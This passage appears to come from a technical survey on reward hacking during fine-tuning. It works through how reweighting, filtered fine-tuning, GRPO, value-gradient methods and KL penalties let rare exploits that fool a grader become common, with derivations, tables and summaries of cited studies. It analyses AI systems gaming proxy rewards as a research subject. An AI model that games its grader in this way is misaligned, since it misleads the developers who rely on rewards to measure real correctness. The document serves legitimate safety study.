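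Starting each fine-tuning run from the base model's weights wouldn't prevent the caps from multiplying, because the target depends on the policy that generated the samples, not on the starting weights. Adding samples from the base policy to the training data in every round does help. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study models that train repeatedly on selected outputs, such as the image a user picks from several. They prove that mixing in reference data keeps the KL divergence bounded while the average reward still rises above its starting value.

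Suppose a share *s* of each round's data comes from best-of-*K* and the rest from the base policy. If *c* is the combined cap after one round, the cap after the next is at most (1 − *s*) + *sKc*. When *s* is below 1/*K*, the cap never exceeds (1 − *s*)/(1 − *sK*). With *K* = 5 and *s* = 10%, no response ever becomes more than 1.8 times as likely as it was at the start. The same limit applies to correct responses, so the model also learns very little. With *s* = 50%, the cap grows without limit, and an exploit that outranks everything else settles at about 48% of responses.

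### Where exact repetition leads

Štrupl and colleagues prove that reward-weighted regression, repeated exactly, converges to a policy that earns the highest possible reward. Their update is

πₙ₊₁(*a* | *s*) = πₙ(*a* | *s*) × Qₙ(*s*, *a*)/Vₙ(*s*).

Here *s* is the situation and *a* is the action. Qₙ(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward after taking *a* in *s* and then following πₙ, and Vₙ(*s*) is the average of Qₙ(*s*, *a*) over actions sampled from πₙ. For a language model that receives one score per response, Qₙ is the response's reward and Vₙ is the average reward for the prompt.

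Each update raises the average reward or leaves it unchanged. For a single prompt with reward *R*, the new average is E[*R*²]/E[*R*], which exceeds the old one by Var(*R*)/E[*R*]. The average therefore keeps rising as long as the policy still produces responses with different rewards.

The proof that the policy converges to the best action tracks the ratio between two actions' probabilities. Each round multiplies that ratio by the ratio of their Q values, so a worse action's probability falls relative to a better one's by a roughly constant factor and eventually goes to zero. In a finite problem, the gap to the best achievable reward shrinks at least geometrically.

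The theorem requires positive rewards, a policy that can represent any set of probabilities, exact values of Q and V, and a starting policy that gives every action a positive probability. A softmax meets the last condition automatically. Under exact repetition, that condition guarantees that even the rarest exploit can come to dominate the policy if it scores highest, so it does more than make strict support uninformative. The update uses only the training reward, so the policy converges to the optimum of the proxy reward, whatever the true reward is.

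Suppose an exploit earns a proxy reward of 1.0, an honest answer earns 0.8, and there are no other responses. The model initially produces one exploit for every 10,000 honest answers. Each reward-weighted round multiplies the odds of the exploit by 1.0/0.8 = 1.25, so the two become equally likely after log(10,000)/log(1.25) rounds, or about 41. Exponential weights with β = 0.1 multiply the odds by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, each round, so this takes five rounds. The numbers of rounds in the table are not rounded up.

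| Method | Exploit reaches 1% | Exploit reaches 50% | Exploit reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights equal to reward | 20.7 | 41.3 | 61.9 |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.25 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Exponential weights, β = 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Distilled best-of-5 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| Pass/fail filter that accepts both | never | never | never |

Exponential weights behave this way because repeating them is the same as lowering the temperature. Applying the weight exp(*R*/β) for *t* rounds is equivalent to applying exp(*tR*/β) once, so ten rounds at β = 0.1 have the same target as one round at β = 0.01. Ferbach and colleagues find the same relationship for repeated selection by users. As the number of options grows, *t* rounds become equivalent to one KL-regularized update with β = 1/*t*. The starting policy matters less with every round, and in the limit it determines only the proportions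 among responses that tie for the highest reward.

How long the exploit takes to spread depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero point for the reward. Štrupl and colleagues observe that adding a constant to all rewards can slow convergence. In the example, adding 1 to both rewards changes the ratio to 2.0/1.8 and delays parity to about 87 rounds. Subtracting 0.7 instead changes the ratio to 0.3/0.1, and parity comes after about eight rounds.

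*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* expects a new hack to spread slowly enough for people to intervene. Reward weights support this, since the exploit in the example would take about 20 rounds to grow from a 1% share to 50%. With exponential weights at β = 0.1, it would take fewer than three. Real runs are also short. Chaudhry's iterated version of filtered fine-tuning has three rounds, and one expert-iteration experiment with GPT-3.5 had 15. Starting from a 0.01% share, the exploit would reach about 0.3% after 15 rounds with reward weights, whereas it would reach 3.9% after three rounds with the exponential weights.

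Noisy rewards create another problem for exponential weights. Štrupl and colleagues give an example with one action that always earns 1 and another that earns 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The first action is better on average, 1 versus 0.67, and reward weighting converges to it. With weights of 3ᴿ, which correspond to β ≈ 0.91, the first action has an average weight of 3 and the second has (1 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 3.67. The second action's probability relative to the first therefore grows by 22% each round, and it eventually replaces the first. If the second action were an exploit that fools the grader only occasionally, exponential weighting would still favour it, even though it lowers the average proxy reward.

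### Why pass/fail rewards are different, and where exactness fails

A filter that accepts two responses leaves their relative odds unchanged after any number of exact rounds, as in the prime-number example. The convergence theorem doesn't fully cover filters, because it requires positive rewards and a filter gives rejected responses zero. But the result for accepted responses doesn't depend on that theorem. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states it for any update that multiplies each response's probability by a function of its reward.

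Real training departs from this in several ways, and the simplest is chance. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO to a Pólya urn, a model in which drawing a ball of one colour means adding more balls of that colour. Even if several correct responses start equally likely, a finite batch will usually contain more of one than another, and training then raises the probability of the one that appeared more often.

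Repeated filtering has a similar problem. In the prime-number example, exploits make up 3.2% of accepted programs. A batch of 100 accepted programs has about a 4% chance of containing no exploits, and about the same chance of containing seven or more. Suppose the model matched each batch exactly and then generated the next one. The average share of exploits across many runs would stay at 3.2%, but each run would eventually produce either no exploits or only exploits, with 3.2% of runs ending in only exploits. Larger batches would slow this process but wouldn't change that percentage.

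Training with small gradient steps also differs from an exact fit. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyses STaR, a form of expert iteration that trains a model on its own successful reasoning. For two accepted responses with probabilities *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ, log(*p*ₐ/*p*ᵦ) changes at the rate (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)/ρ, where ρ is the total probability of all accepted responses. The more common response therefore becomes more likely relative to the rarer one until it dominates.

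This works against a rare exploit when a correct response is common, as it would be in the prime-number example if each class were a single program. It favours the exploit on a hard prompt where the exploit is more common than the correct response. In the same analysis, GRPO does not change the ratio, apart from random drift due to finite batches.

A third departure from exact reweighting comes from using one set of parameters for every prompt. Li and colleagues used policy gradients to train a transformer small enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. It trained on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted responses, and exact reweighting would have kept that share unchanged. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5% on average.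 When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the average rose to 16.0%, though the runs varied widely and the median was 11%.

This happens because an update on one problem also changes the model's answers to the others. Training on problems where a given wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on all problems, and training on problems where it is rejected makes it less likely through negative advantages. When the researchers gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared the wrong answer no longer mattered. Because filtered fine-tuning discards rejected responses, it lacks these negative advantages, and the size of the effect, and perhaps its direction, could differ with that method.

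## Do policy-gradient methods escape the support of their samples?

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, weights each sampled response by its reward instead of its advantage. When no reward is negative, its first update is the same as that of reward-weighted regression. Any difference between policy-gradient and reweighting methods must therefore come from later steps or from features that PPO and GRPO add to REINFORCE.

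### The shared first step

Let π₀ be the policy that generated the samples and *R*(*y*) ≥ 0 the reward. Reward-weighted regression maximizes Σ π₀(*y*) *R*(*y*) log π(*y*). Training starts at π = π₀, where the gradient of this objective is

Σ π₀(*y*) *R*(*y*) ∇log π₀(*y*).

REINFORCE maximizes the average reward, Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*). Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient at π₀ is Σ π₀(*y*) *R*(*y*) ∇log π₀(*y*). With a pass/fail reward, the first gradient step of filtered fine-tuning from π₀ has the same direction.

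The methods differ from the second step onwards. Reward-weighted regression keeps fitting the same samples until the network matches the reweighted distribution, while REINFORCE discards them and draws new samples from the updated policy. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (2020) proves that, with positive returns, each REINFORCE update is one gradient step towards the reward-weighted version of the current policy.

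*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) lists the improved policy that each of several algorithms moves towards. This target is proportional to π × *Q* for policy gradients and to π × exp(*A*/τ) for advantage-weighted regression, where τ is a temperature. For PPO it is proportional to exp(*Q*/τ), with no factor of π. Fitting PPO's target exactly would make a rare exploit as likely as a common answer with the same score, just as the weights divided by π₀ do in the earlier example. PPO stays far from this target because it limits how much each batch can change the policy, and its first step on a batch follows the ordinary policy gradient.

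### Natural gradients are repeated reweighting

The link is even closer for the natural policy gradient, which measures step size by how much the policy changes rather than how much the parameters change. In a tabular model, each response has its own adjustable score θ(*y*), and π(*y*) is proportional to exp(θ(*y*)). The ordinary gradient of the average reward with respect to θ(*y*) is π(*y*) *A*(*y*).

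The natural gradient is the vector *v* that solves *Fv* = π*A*, where *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which for this model has entries π(*y*) − π(*y*)² on the diagonal and −π(*y*)π(*y*′) elsewhere. Trying *v* = *A* gives π(*y*)*A*(*y*) − π(*y*) Σ π*A*. The average advantage is zero, so the second term vanishes and *v* = *A* is a solution. A step of size η therefore adds η*A*(*y*) to each score, and the new policy is

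π₁(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(η*A*(*y*)) / *Z*.

This is exponential reweighting with β = 1/η. The factors multiply across steps, as they do across repeated rounds of exponential weights, so 100 steps with η = 0.04 produce the same policy as one exact round with β = 0.25. So a policy-gradient method can satisfy the support constraint and preserve the exploit share exactly.

Ordinary gradients change each response's score in proportion to its probability, π(*y*), so the scores of rare responses change more slowly than those of common ones with the same reward. Language-model training does not follow this rule exactly, because it estimates gradients from small batches, passes them through optimizers such as Adam, and changes parameters that affect every prompt.

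### Negative weights

The negative advantages in PPO and GRPO do not change the first step on average. An advantage is a reward minus a baseline, and *Diffusion Controller* (2026), a paper on training image generators, notes that baselines do not change the expected gradient. A baseline's expected contribution is proportional to Σ π ∇log π = ∇Σ π, which is zero because probabilities sum to one.

PPO can raise the probability of programs that are missing from a batch. About 5% of eight-sample batches from the base policy on the prime-number prompt contain only failing programs. Filtered fine-tuning makes no update on such a batch. With PPO, if the second network correctly estimates the average reward at 0.31, each failing program still gets an advantage of −0.31. In a tabular model with one correct program, one exploit and one failing program, one gradient step of size 1 then raises the probability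 of the correct program from 30% to 34.1% and that of the exploit from 1.00% to 1.04%, although the batch contained neither.

GRPO gives all eight failures an advantage of zero, so it learns nothing from them either. It gives failures negative weights only in groups that also contain a success.

In a tabular model, lowering one response's probability raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so a rare exploit gains very little. This need not hold in a neural network. If most failing programs search for primes and make an arithmetic error, lowering their probability may also lower that of correct programs that search for primes, making programs that use lookup tables relatively more likely.

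A second difference appears when an algorithm takes several steps on one batch. Weighted imitation stops once the model matches the weighted samples, but an objective with negative weights has no such stopping point. PPO and GRPO therefore clip the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, and stop pushing it in the rewarded direction once it leaves a chosen range. The clip applies only to sampled responses, so it doesn't directly limit how much probability an unsampled response can gain.

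*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes a related fault in image generators trained with GRPO. During training, the average ratio of new-policy to old-policy probability among sampled outputs drifts below one, and the clip no longer restrains updates as intended. Weighted by the old policy, these ratios must average one over all possible outputs, so a true shortfall in a batch means that probability has moved to outputs not in the batch. Those outputs could be better images or exploits.

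### Hard prompts and fresh samples

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. If one of eight responses passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the passing response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about 2.65. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, the advantage is 2.47. Without normalization, it would be 0.875.

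This changes which prompts have the most influence, as the total weight on passing responses shows.

| Passing responses among eight | Filter: weight of each | Filter: total | GRPO: advantage of each | GRPO: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 0.38 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Under the filter, a prompt with one success has a seventh of the influence of a prompt with seven successes. Under GRPO the two have equal influence, and prompts that the model always passes have none. The extra weight on hard prompts helps a model learn from rare correct answers, but it also favours exploits when the model can pass those prompts only by cheating. Filtered fine-tuning can put a similar emphasis on hard prompts if developers keep one response per prompt, so this difference comes from common practice rather than from the methods themselves.

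Frequent resampling also matters in practice. If an exploit starts at one in a million, its odds must rise 100-fold per round to make it as likely as all other responses combined after three rounds. Over 300 policy updates, its odds need to rise only 4.7% per update. A cap on each update therefore gives almost no protection over a whole run.

The exploit must still appear in the samples, and sampling from the updated policy can make that more or less likely. An exploit that occurs once in 100,000 responses has a 17% chance of appearing at least once in 19,200 samples from the base policy. If training on other responses makes the exploit ten times more likely for the second half of the samples, that chance rises to 65%, and if it makes the exploit ten times less likely, the chance falls to 10%.

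### When exploits gain on correct responses

Moya and colleagues work out how policy gradients divide probability between correct responses and exploits that earn the same reward. They assume exact gradients, very small steps and a fixed grader. Let *p* be the acceptance rate, *q* the share of accepted responses that are exploits, and *z* = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) the corresponding log-odds.

For each class of response, let *s* be the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the class fastest. Write *s*_E for exploits, *s*_C for correct responses and *s*_F for failing ones. Moya and colleagues show that *z* changes at the rate

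*p*(1 − *p*) × [(*s*_E − *s*_C) · (*s*_C − *s*_F) + *q* ‖*s*_E − *s*_C‖²].

The exploit share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. This is their Proposition 3.2.

They call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that favours correct responses over failing ones also favours exploits over correct responses, and negative when that change works against exploits. They call the second term hack bias, and it is never negative. Exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so the gradient favours them more as that share grows.

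The tabular model with one response of each kind makes this concrete. There, ‖*s*_E − *s*_C‖² = 2, so hack bias is 2*q*, and leakage is −1. The log-odds therefore change at the rate

*p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1).

Exploits gain on correct responses only if they already make up more than half of accepted responses. On the prime-number prompt, *p* = 0.31 and *q* = 0.032, so the rate is −0.20 and exploits lose ground. By the time acceptance reaches 99%, the exploit share has fallen from 3.2% to 0.2%, whereas exact filtering would have left it at 3.2%.

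On a harder prompt, suppose the base policy writes 4% correct programs, 6% exploits and 90% failing programs. Exact filtering keeps the exploit share at 60%. Gradient ascent raises it to 92% by the time acceptance reaches 99%.

REINFORCE and filtered fine-tuning share a first step, which raises the probability of the more common accepted response faster. If filtered fine-tuning continues on the same samples, the rarer response catches up and the original proportions return. REINFORCE resamples before this happens, so its next target incorporates the imbalance. Filtered fine-tuning drifts in the same way if each round stops early, as in the earlier analysis of STaR. The natural gradient would not cause this drift, since it multiplies both responses' probabilities by the same factor.

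The threshold of one half also depends on there being one text of each kind. Suppose the correct answers to the prime-number prompt, with a total probability of 30%, were spread evenly over 1,000 different programs, while the exploit remained a single text with probability 1%. The exploit would be the most common accepted text, and its share would rise from 3.2% to 3.9% instead of falling. Exploits that vary little, such as a fixed phrase that fools a grader, therefore have an advantage over more varied correct answers.

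Shared parameters can move the threshold much further. Moya and colleagues test this on a model with eight prompts, 48 responses to each, and four trainable parameters that act on features of the responses. Correct responses and exploits have the same average value on the first feature, but on the second the average is −1 for correct responses and +1 for exploits. They vary μ, the average value of failing responses on the second feature. At the start of training, leakage is −2(1 + μ) and hack bias is 4*q*, so exploits gain if *q* exceeds (1 + μ)/2.

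With μ = −0.5, failing responses partly resemble correct ones, and the threshold falls to 25%. When runs start with an exploit share of 30%, that share grows as acceptance rises, whereas it would shrink in the tabular model. Correct responses become more common at first, then less common. Correctness improves throughout in runs that start at 10% and declines throughout in those that start at 50%. With μ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%, and a run that starts at 30% improves throughout. With μ = −1.5, exploits gain at first, whatever their share.

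The same starting proportions can therefore lead to more or less gaming, depending on which responses the model treats as similar. The theory cannot predict the outcome for a large language model without this information. However, Moya and colleagues also found a case in which GRPO raised a language model's reward while its correctness fell.

Their results on what can be learned from a grader's rewards also apply to reweighting. If we swap the labels on a set of accepted responses, so that every correct response becomes an exploit and every exploit becomes correct, the grader still gives the same rewards. Any training method that uses only prompts, responses and rewards therefore makes the same updates. Updates that reduce exploits under the original labels reduce correct responses under the swapped ones, so no such method can guarantee under both labellings that it will reduce exploits without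 losing correct responses. A filter can keep the share of exploits the same, but it needs outside information about correctness to guarantee a lower share.

### What reinforcement learning gained and lost

Wu and colleagues measured how far policy gradients move a language model beyond its base policy's effective support. They sampled responses to each benchmark question from a base model and a version of it trained with RLVR, usually 1,024 to 16,384 from each. A question counts as gained if only the trained model passes at least once, and as lost if only the base model does.

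The main model studied was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an extended form of GRPO. Its second version passed 2,388 of the questions that the base model could pass and failed 175 of them. It also passed 48 that the base model could not. Neither model passed the remaining 793. Across six trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, newly passed questions made up at most 2% of the trained model's successes, and each model lost more questions than it gained.

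Chance accounts for some of these changes. If both models have a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving a question on each attempt, and each makes 2,048 attempts, only one of them will solve it about 46% of the time, and the question will be counted as gained or lost. But chance would produce similar numbers of gains and losses, so it does not explain why losses were more than three times as common as gains for ProRL.

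Exact reweighting does not explain the losses either. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a pass/fail reward, it never lowers the chance of passing a question in a given number of attempts. Real policy-gradient training must therefore depart from exact reweighting. Interference between prompts and the loss of rare responses in finite batches are plausible causes, but the experiments do not separate their effects.

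The losses can grow as training continues. In a separate run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had gained 13 olympiad problems and lost 22 after 30 steps. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

Training on data the model did not write can widen support more than policy-gradient training does. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model on the same dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning gained 28 questions and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34, with 256 attempts at each question. The supervised dataset can introduce solutions that the model did not write, so this result does not favour filtered fine-tuning, which uses only the model's own samples.

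Policy gradients rarely made the model pass questions that thousands of base-model samples had failed, but they were very good at making rare successes common. On one graph-colouring task, the base model solved about 2% of the puzzles with eight attempts at each, whereas the model trained with ProRL solved 88% with one. The base model solved 90% with 4,096 attempts, so it could already solve most of the puzzles, though rarely. A rare exploit could become just as common, so the small number of newly solved questions is only partly reassuring.

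Many of the benchmarks also check only the final answer, and in thousands of attempts a model may sometimes reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that rare false acceptances can affect the counts when models get many attempts. Some of the lost successes may therefore have been lucky guesses.

### Value gradients leave the data

Value-gradient methods can leave the samples more directly. The one that Park and colleagues compared with advantage-weighted regression, called DDPG+BC, maximizes

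*Q*(*s*, μ(*s*)) + α log π(*a* | *s*),

where *s* is the situation, μ(*s*) is the policy's average action, *a* is the recorded action and α sets the strength of the pull towards recorded behaviour. As in the steering example, DDPG+BC can extrapolate beyond the convex hull of the recorded actions, while advantage-weighted regression stays within it.

The comparison covered eight simulated robot tasks, each with two ways of learning *Q*. DDPG+BC did as well as or better than advantage-weighted regression in 15 of the 16 settings. The gap was largest on a walking task with varied, low-quality data, where DDPG+BC scored 191 to advantage-weighted regression's 99 with one *Q*, and 193 to 94 with the other. The exception was on a task in which a robot manipulates objects using camera images, where DDPG+BC scored 20 and advantage-weighted regression 23.

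Park and colleagues give two reasons besides extrapolation. Exponential weights can let a few samples dominate, since a sample with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². The weights are also always positive, so a flexible network with little data can memorize every recorded action, good or bad, and revert to plain imitation.

The study measured task performance and did not look for gaming, but it offers indirect evidence because *Q* served as the proxy and performance as the true reward. If DDPG+BC had mainly exploited errors in *Q*, it would have performed badly. But Park and colleagues tuned the strength of the pull towards the data separately for each setting and amount of data, and reported the best results. Developers who have only the proxy could not tune it this way, and a weaker pull might let the policy exploit errors in *Q*.

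Image generation provides more direct evidence, because images are continuous and many image scores are differentiable. Geometry suggests why a gradient should find exploits faster than sampling. If an image has *d* adjustable numbers, a small step along the gradient raises the score √*d* times as much as a typical random step of the same size changes it. With *d* = 10,000, even the best of 1,000 random steps raises the score only about 3% as much as the gradient step. Following the gradient may therefore easily produce a pattern that raises the score without improving the picture, even if sampling would almost never produce it.

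*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) trained Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into an image over many steps. The method differentiates the final image's score back through those steps to the model's parameters. One score was a network's prediction of how people would rate the image's beauty from 1 to 10. With the names of 45 common animals as prompts, the method raised this score more than 200 times as fast as policy gradients did.

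The images improved at first, then collapsed into near-identical pictures with high scores. Clark and colleagues call this reward hacking and suggest that fast optimizers could help developers find flaws in a reward. They also used the method to make adversarial examples, images designed to fool a classifier.

Policy gradients can produce similar failures without differentiating the reward. According to Liu and colleagues, image generators trained with GRPO may keep gaining reward late in training while their pictures develop artefacts, oversaturated colours and a monotonous style. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes reward hacking in image generators to giving every generation step the same final reward, even though early steps set the layout and late ones refine details. Standard GRPO for images also gives every step the same reward, so this explanation would cover policy gradients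 as well as methods that differentiate the reward.

Some earlier work applied reweighting to images by generating them with the original model, then giving higher-scoring ones more weight in fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues describe this work but do not measure how often reweighting leads to gaming. Their experiment shows that reward gradients can quickly reach a degenerate high-scoring image, but not whether reweighting would reach it or how much longer that would take.

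*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that value-gradient methods need a differentiable reward, so developers must train a network to approximate the feedback even when accurate feedback already exists. A value-gradient method then optimizes the approximation and can exploit its errors, whereas policy gradients and reweighting can use the accurate feedback directly.

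## Does a KL penalty give the same protection?

Developers who train language models with policy gradients often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from an earlier version of the model. This penalty is the usual safeguard against gaming in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model supplies the score. In theory it leads to the same policy as exponential reweighting, but the two methods can produce very different policies in practice. A limit on KL divergence is also much weaker than a probability cap when the exploit is rare.

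### The same target in theory

For one prompt, the KL-regularized objective is

Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where *R* is the proxy reward, β is the penalty coefficient and π₀ is the reference policy. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. Advantage-weighted regression starts from the same trade-off, so the exact optimum is again the exponentially reweighted policy, π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β)/*Z*.

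This optimum has the same strengths and weaknesses as one exact round of exponential weights. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, notes that if two outputs are equally likely under the reference, their ranking at the optimum depends only on the proxy reward. The penalty therefore cannot distinguish a good response from an equally likely one that the proxy overrates.

Sampling can approach the same target without a KL penalty. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws *n* responses and selects one at random with probability proportional to exp(*R*/β). As *n* grows, the distribution of the selected response converges to π\*, and the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. For any finite *n*, the method has the same probability cap as best-of-*n*.

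KL-regularized training and weighted imitation measure distance from the target π\* differently. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that KL-regularized training amounts to approximating π\*. Its objective equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*, and this divergence is averaged over the new policy's responses. Weighted imitation minimizes the divergence in the other direction, averaged over the target's responses.

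Both divergences are zero if the network fits the target exactly, but if it can't, minimizing each one gives a different approximation. In the prime-number example with β = 0.25, exploits make up 3.1% of the target. A policy that drops them and keeps everything else in proportion is only 0.03 nats from the target by the policy-gradient measure but infinitely far by the imitation measure. The policy-gradient measure's tolerance for dropping rare outputs helps when exploits are rare, but on a prompt where exploits dominate the target, a policy can drop the few correct answers with an equally small divergence.

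### Why practice differs

Neither family computes the exact optimum, because training runs are finite. The result of a policy-gradient run depends partly on when the developers stop training.

Many developers now omit the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the penalty slows training and that recent work with rule-based rewards, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, has abandoned it. With a pass/fail grader and any positive penalty coefficient β, however small, the optimal policy keeps accepted responses in their original proportions to one another. At β = 0, every policy that writes only accepted responses is optimal, including one that writes only exploits, and the path of training determines which one the developers get.

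Other papers keep the penalty but update the reference during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL term can come to dominate the loss in long runs, leaving the policy almost stationary. It therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes the reference at fixed intervals, so that the policy can keep moving without a single large jump.

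After each reset, the KL penalty no longer counts how far the policy has already moved. Ackermann and colleagues show that, if training reaches the optimum each time, the *i*th stage has the same optimum as a single run with coefficient β/*i*. Repeated rounds of exponential weights lower the temperature in the same way. Ackermann and colleagues still favour resets over a fixed reference, because in their experiments resets led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate. They attribute much reward hacking to narrow peaks in the proxy reward, and distance from the original model doesn't measure how narrow a peak is.

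A mistake in the code can also remove the penalty's effect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* warns that differentiating the log-ratio log(π/π₀) on fixed samples doesn't generally give the gradient of the KL divergence. On samples from the current policy, that calculation gives the average of ∇log π, which is zero. A run could therefore include a KL term that, on average, doesn't pull the policy towards the reference.

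### What a KL budget allows

Suppose training does keep the KL divergence within a budget of *B* nats. Let *p* be the total probability of all versions of an exploit under the base policy, and *P* their total probability under the new one. The divergence splits into three parts: the cost of moving probability between exploits and other responses, the cost of rearranging probability among the exploits, and the cost of rearranging it among the other responses. None of these can be negative, so the cost of the move alone must fit within the budget:

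*P* log(*P*/*p*) + (1 − *P*) log((1 − *P*)/(1 − *p*)) ≤ *B*.

A policy can use the whole budget by multiplying the probability of every exploit by *P*/*p* and that of every other response by (1 − *P*)/(1 − *p*).

Best-of-*n* provides a natural budget for comparison. If no two responses tie and each is individually improbable, a response's rank *u* is roughly uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The best of *n* draws has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, so its KL divergence is the average of log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*. The average of log *u* under this density is −1/*n*, which gives

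log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Ties in reward also make the true divergence smaller than the formula's value. On the prime-number prompt, best-of-8 moves the policy 0.93 nats, while the formula gives 1.20.

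For *n* = 64, the KL bound is 3.17 nats. A general policy within that bound can raise an exploit's frequency from one in a million responses to about 27%. Best-of-64 can raise it to at most 64 in a million, or 0.0064%.

| Exploit's base probability | Most that a 3.17-nat KL budget allows | Most that best-of-64 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 56% | 6.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 27% | 0.0064% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 18% | 0.0000064% |

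KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so limiting it can still let some responses become far more likely. Under the 27% policy, each exploit is about 270,000 times as likely as before, a log-ratio of 12.5 nats. The other 73% of responses are slightly less likely, with a log-ratio of about −0.3, so the weighted average, which is the KL divergence, is 3.17 nats. Best-of-64 caps the log-ratio of every response at log 64, or 4.16 nats.

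The table also shows that rarity gives little protection under a KL budget. The inequality implies that *P* is at most (*B* + log 2)/log(1/*p*), which falls slowly as *p* shrinks. Making an exploit a thousand times rarer lowers its cap a thousandfold but reduces the KL limit only from 27% to 18%.

Training won't always use the budget this way. If the exploit earns the same reward as correct programs that the model writes 30% of the time, the KL-regularized optimum raises the probability of both by the same factor, about three. The worst case occurs when only the exploit scores. If it earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, a KL coefficient of about 0.078 produces the 27% policy.

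### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL budget can fail more completely when the proxy reward is unbounded. They write the proxy as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is a response's true value and *X* is the grader's error. The result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *t* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−*at*) with *a* > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

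If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. The proof constructs a policy that gives a total probability of *c*/*t* to responses scoring above a threshold *t*. These responses add at least about *c* to the average reward, whatever the threshold. The KL divergence is roughly (*c*/*t*) log(1/*p*), where *p* is the total probability of these responses under the base policy. Under heavy tails, log(1/*p*) grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks to zero as *t* increases.

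For example, suppose the base policy's reward exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above a million to 1 in 100,000 adds the same amount, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the reward instead had a light tail, exceeding *t* with probability e^(−*t*), any policy that raised the average by 15 would have a KL divergence of at least 12.2 nats.

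When *V* is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy can barely improve it, so nearly all of the proxy gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If instead *X* and *V* are independent and both light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

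The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed coefficient is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence. They expect more trouble when developers cap the divergence or hold it at a target by adjusting the coefficient. A bounded reward, such as pass or fail, rules out the extreme result but doesn't prevent the 27% exploit.

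Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to real graders, using two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The rewards were mostly consistent with light tails, though Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored about 1.9 above the average, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

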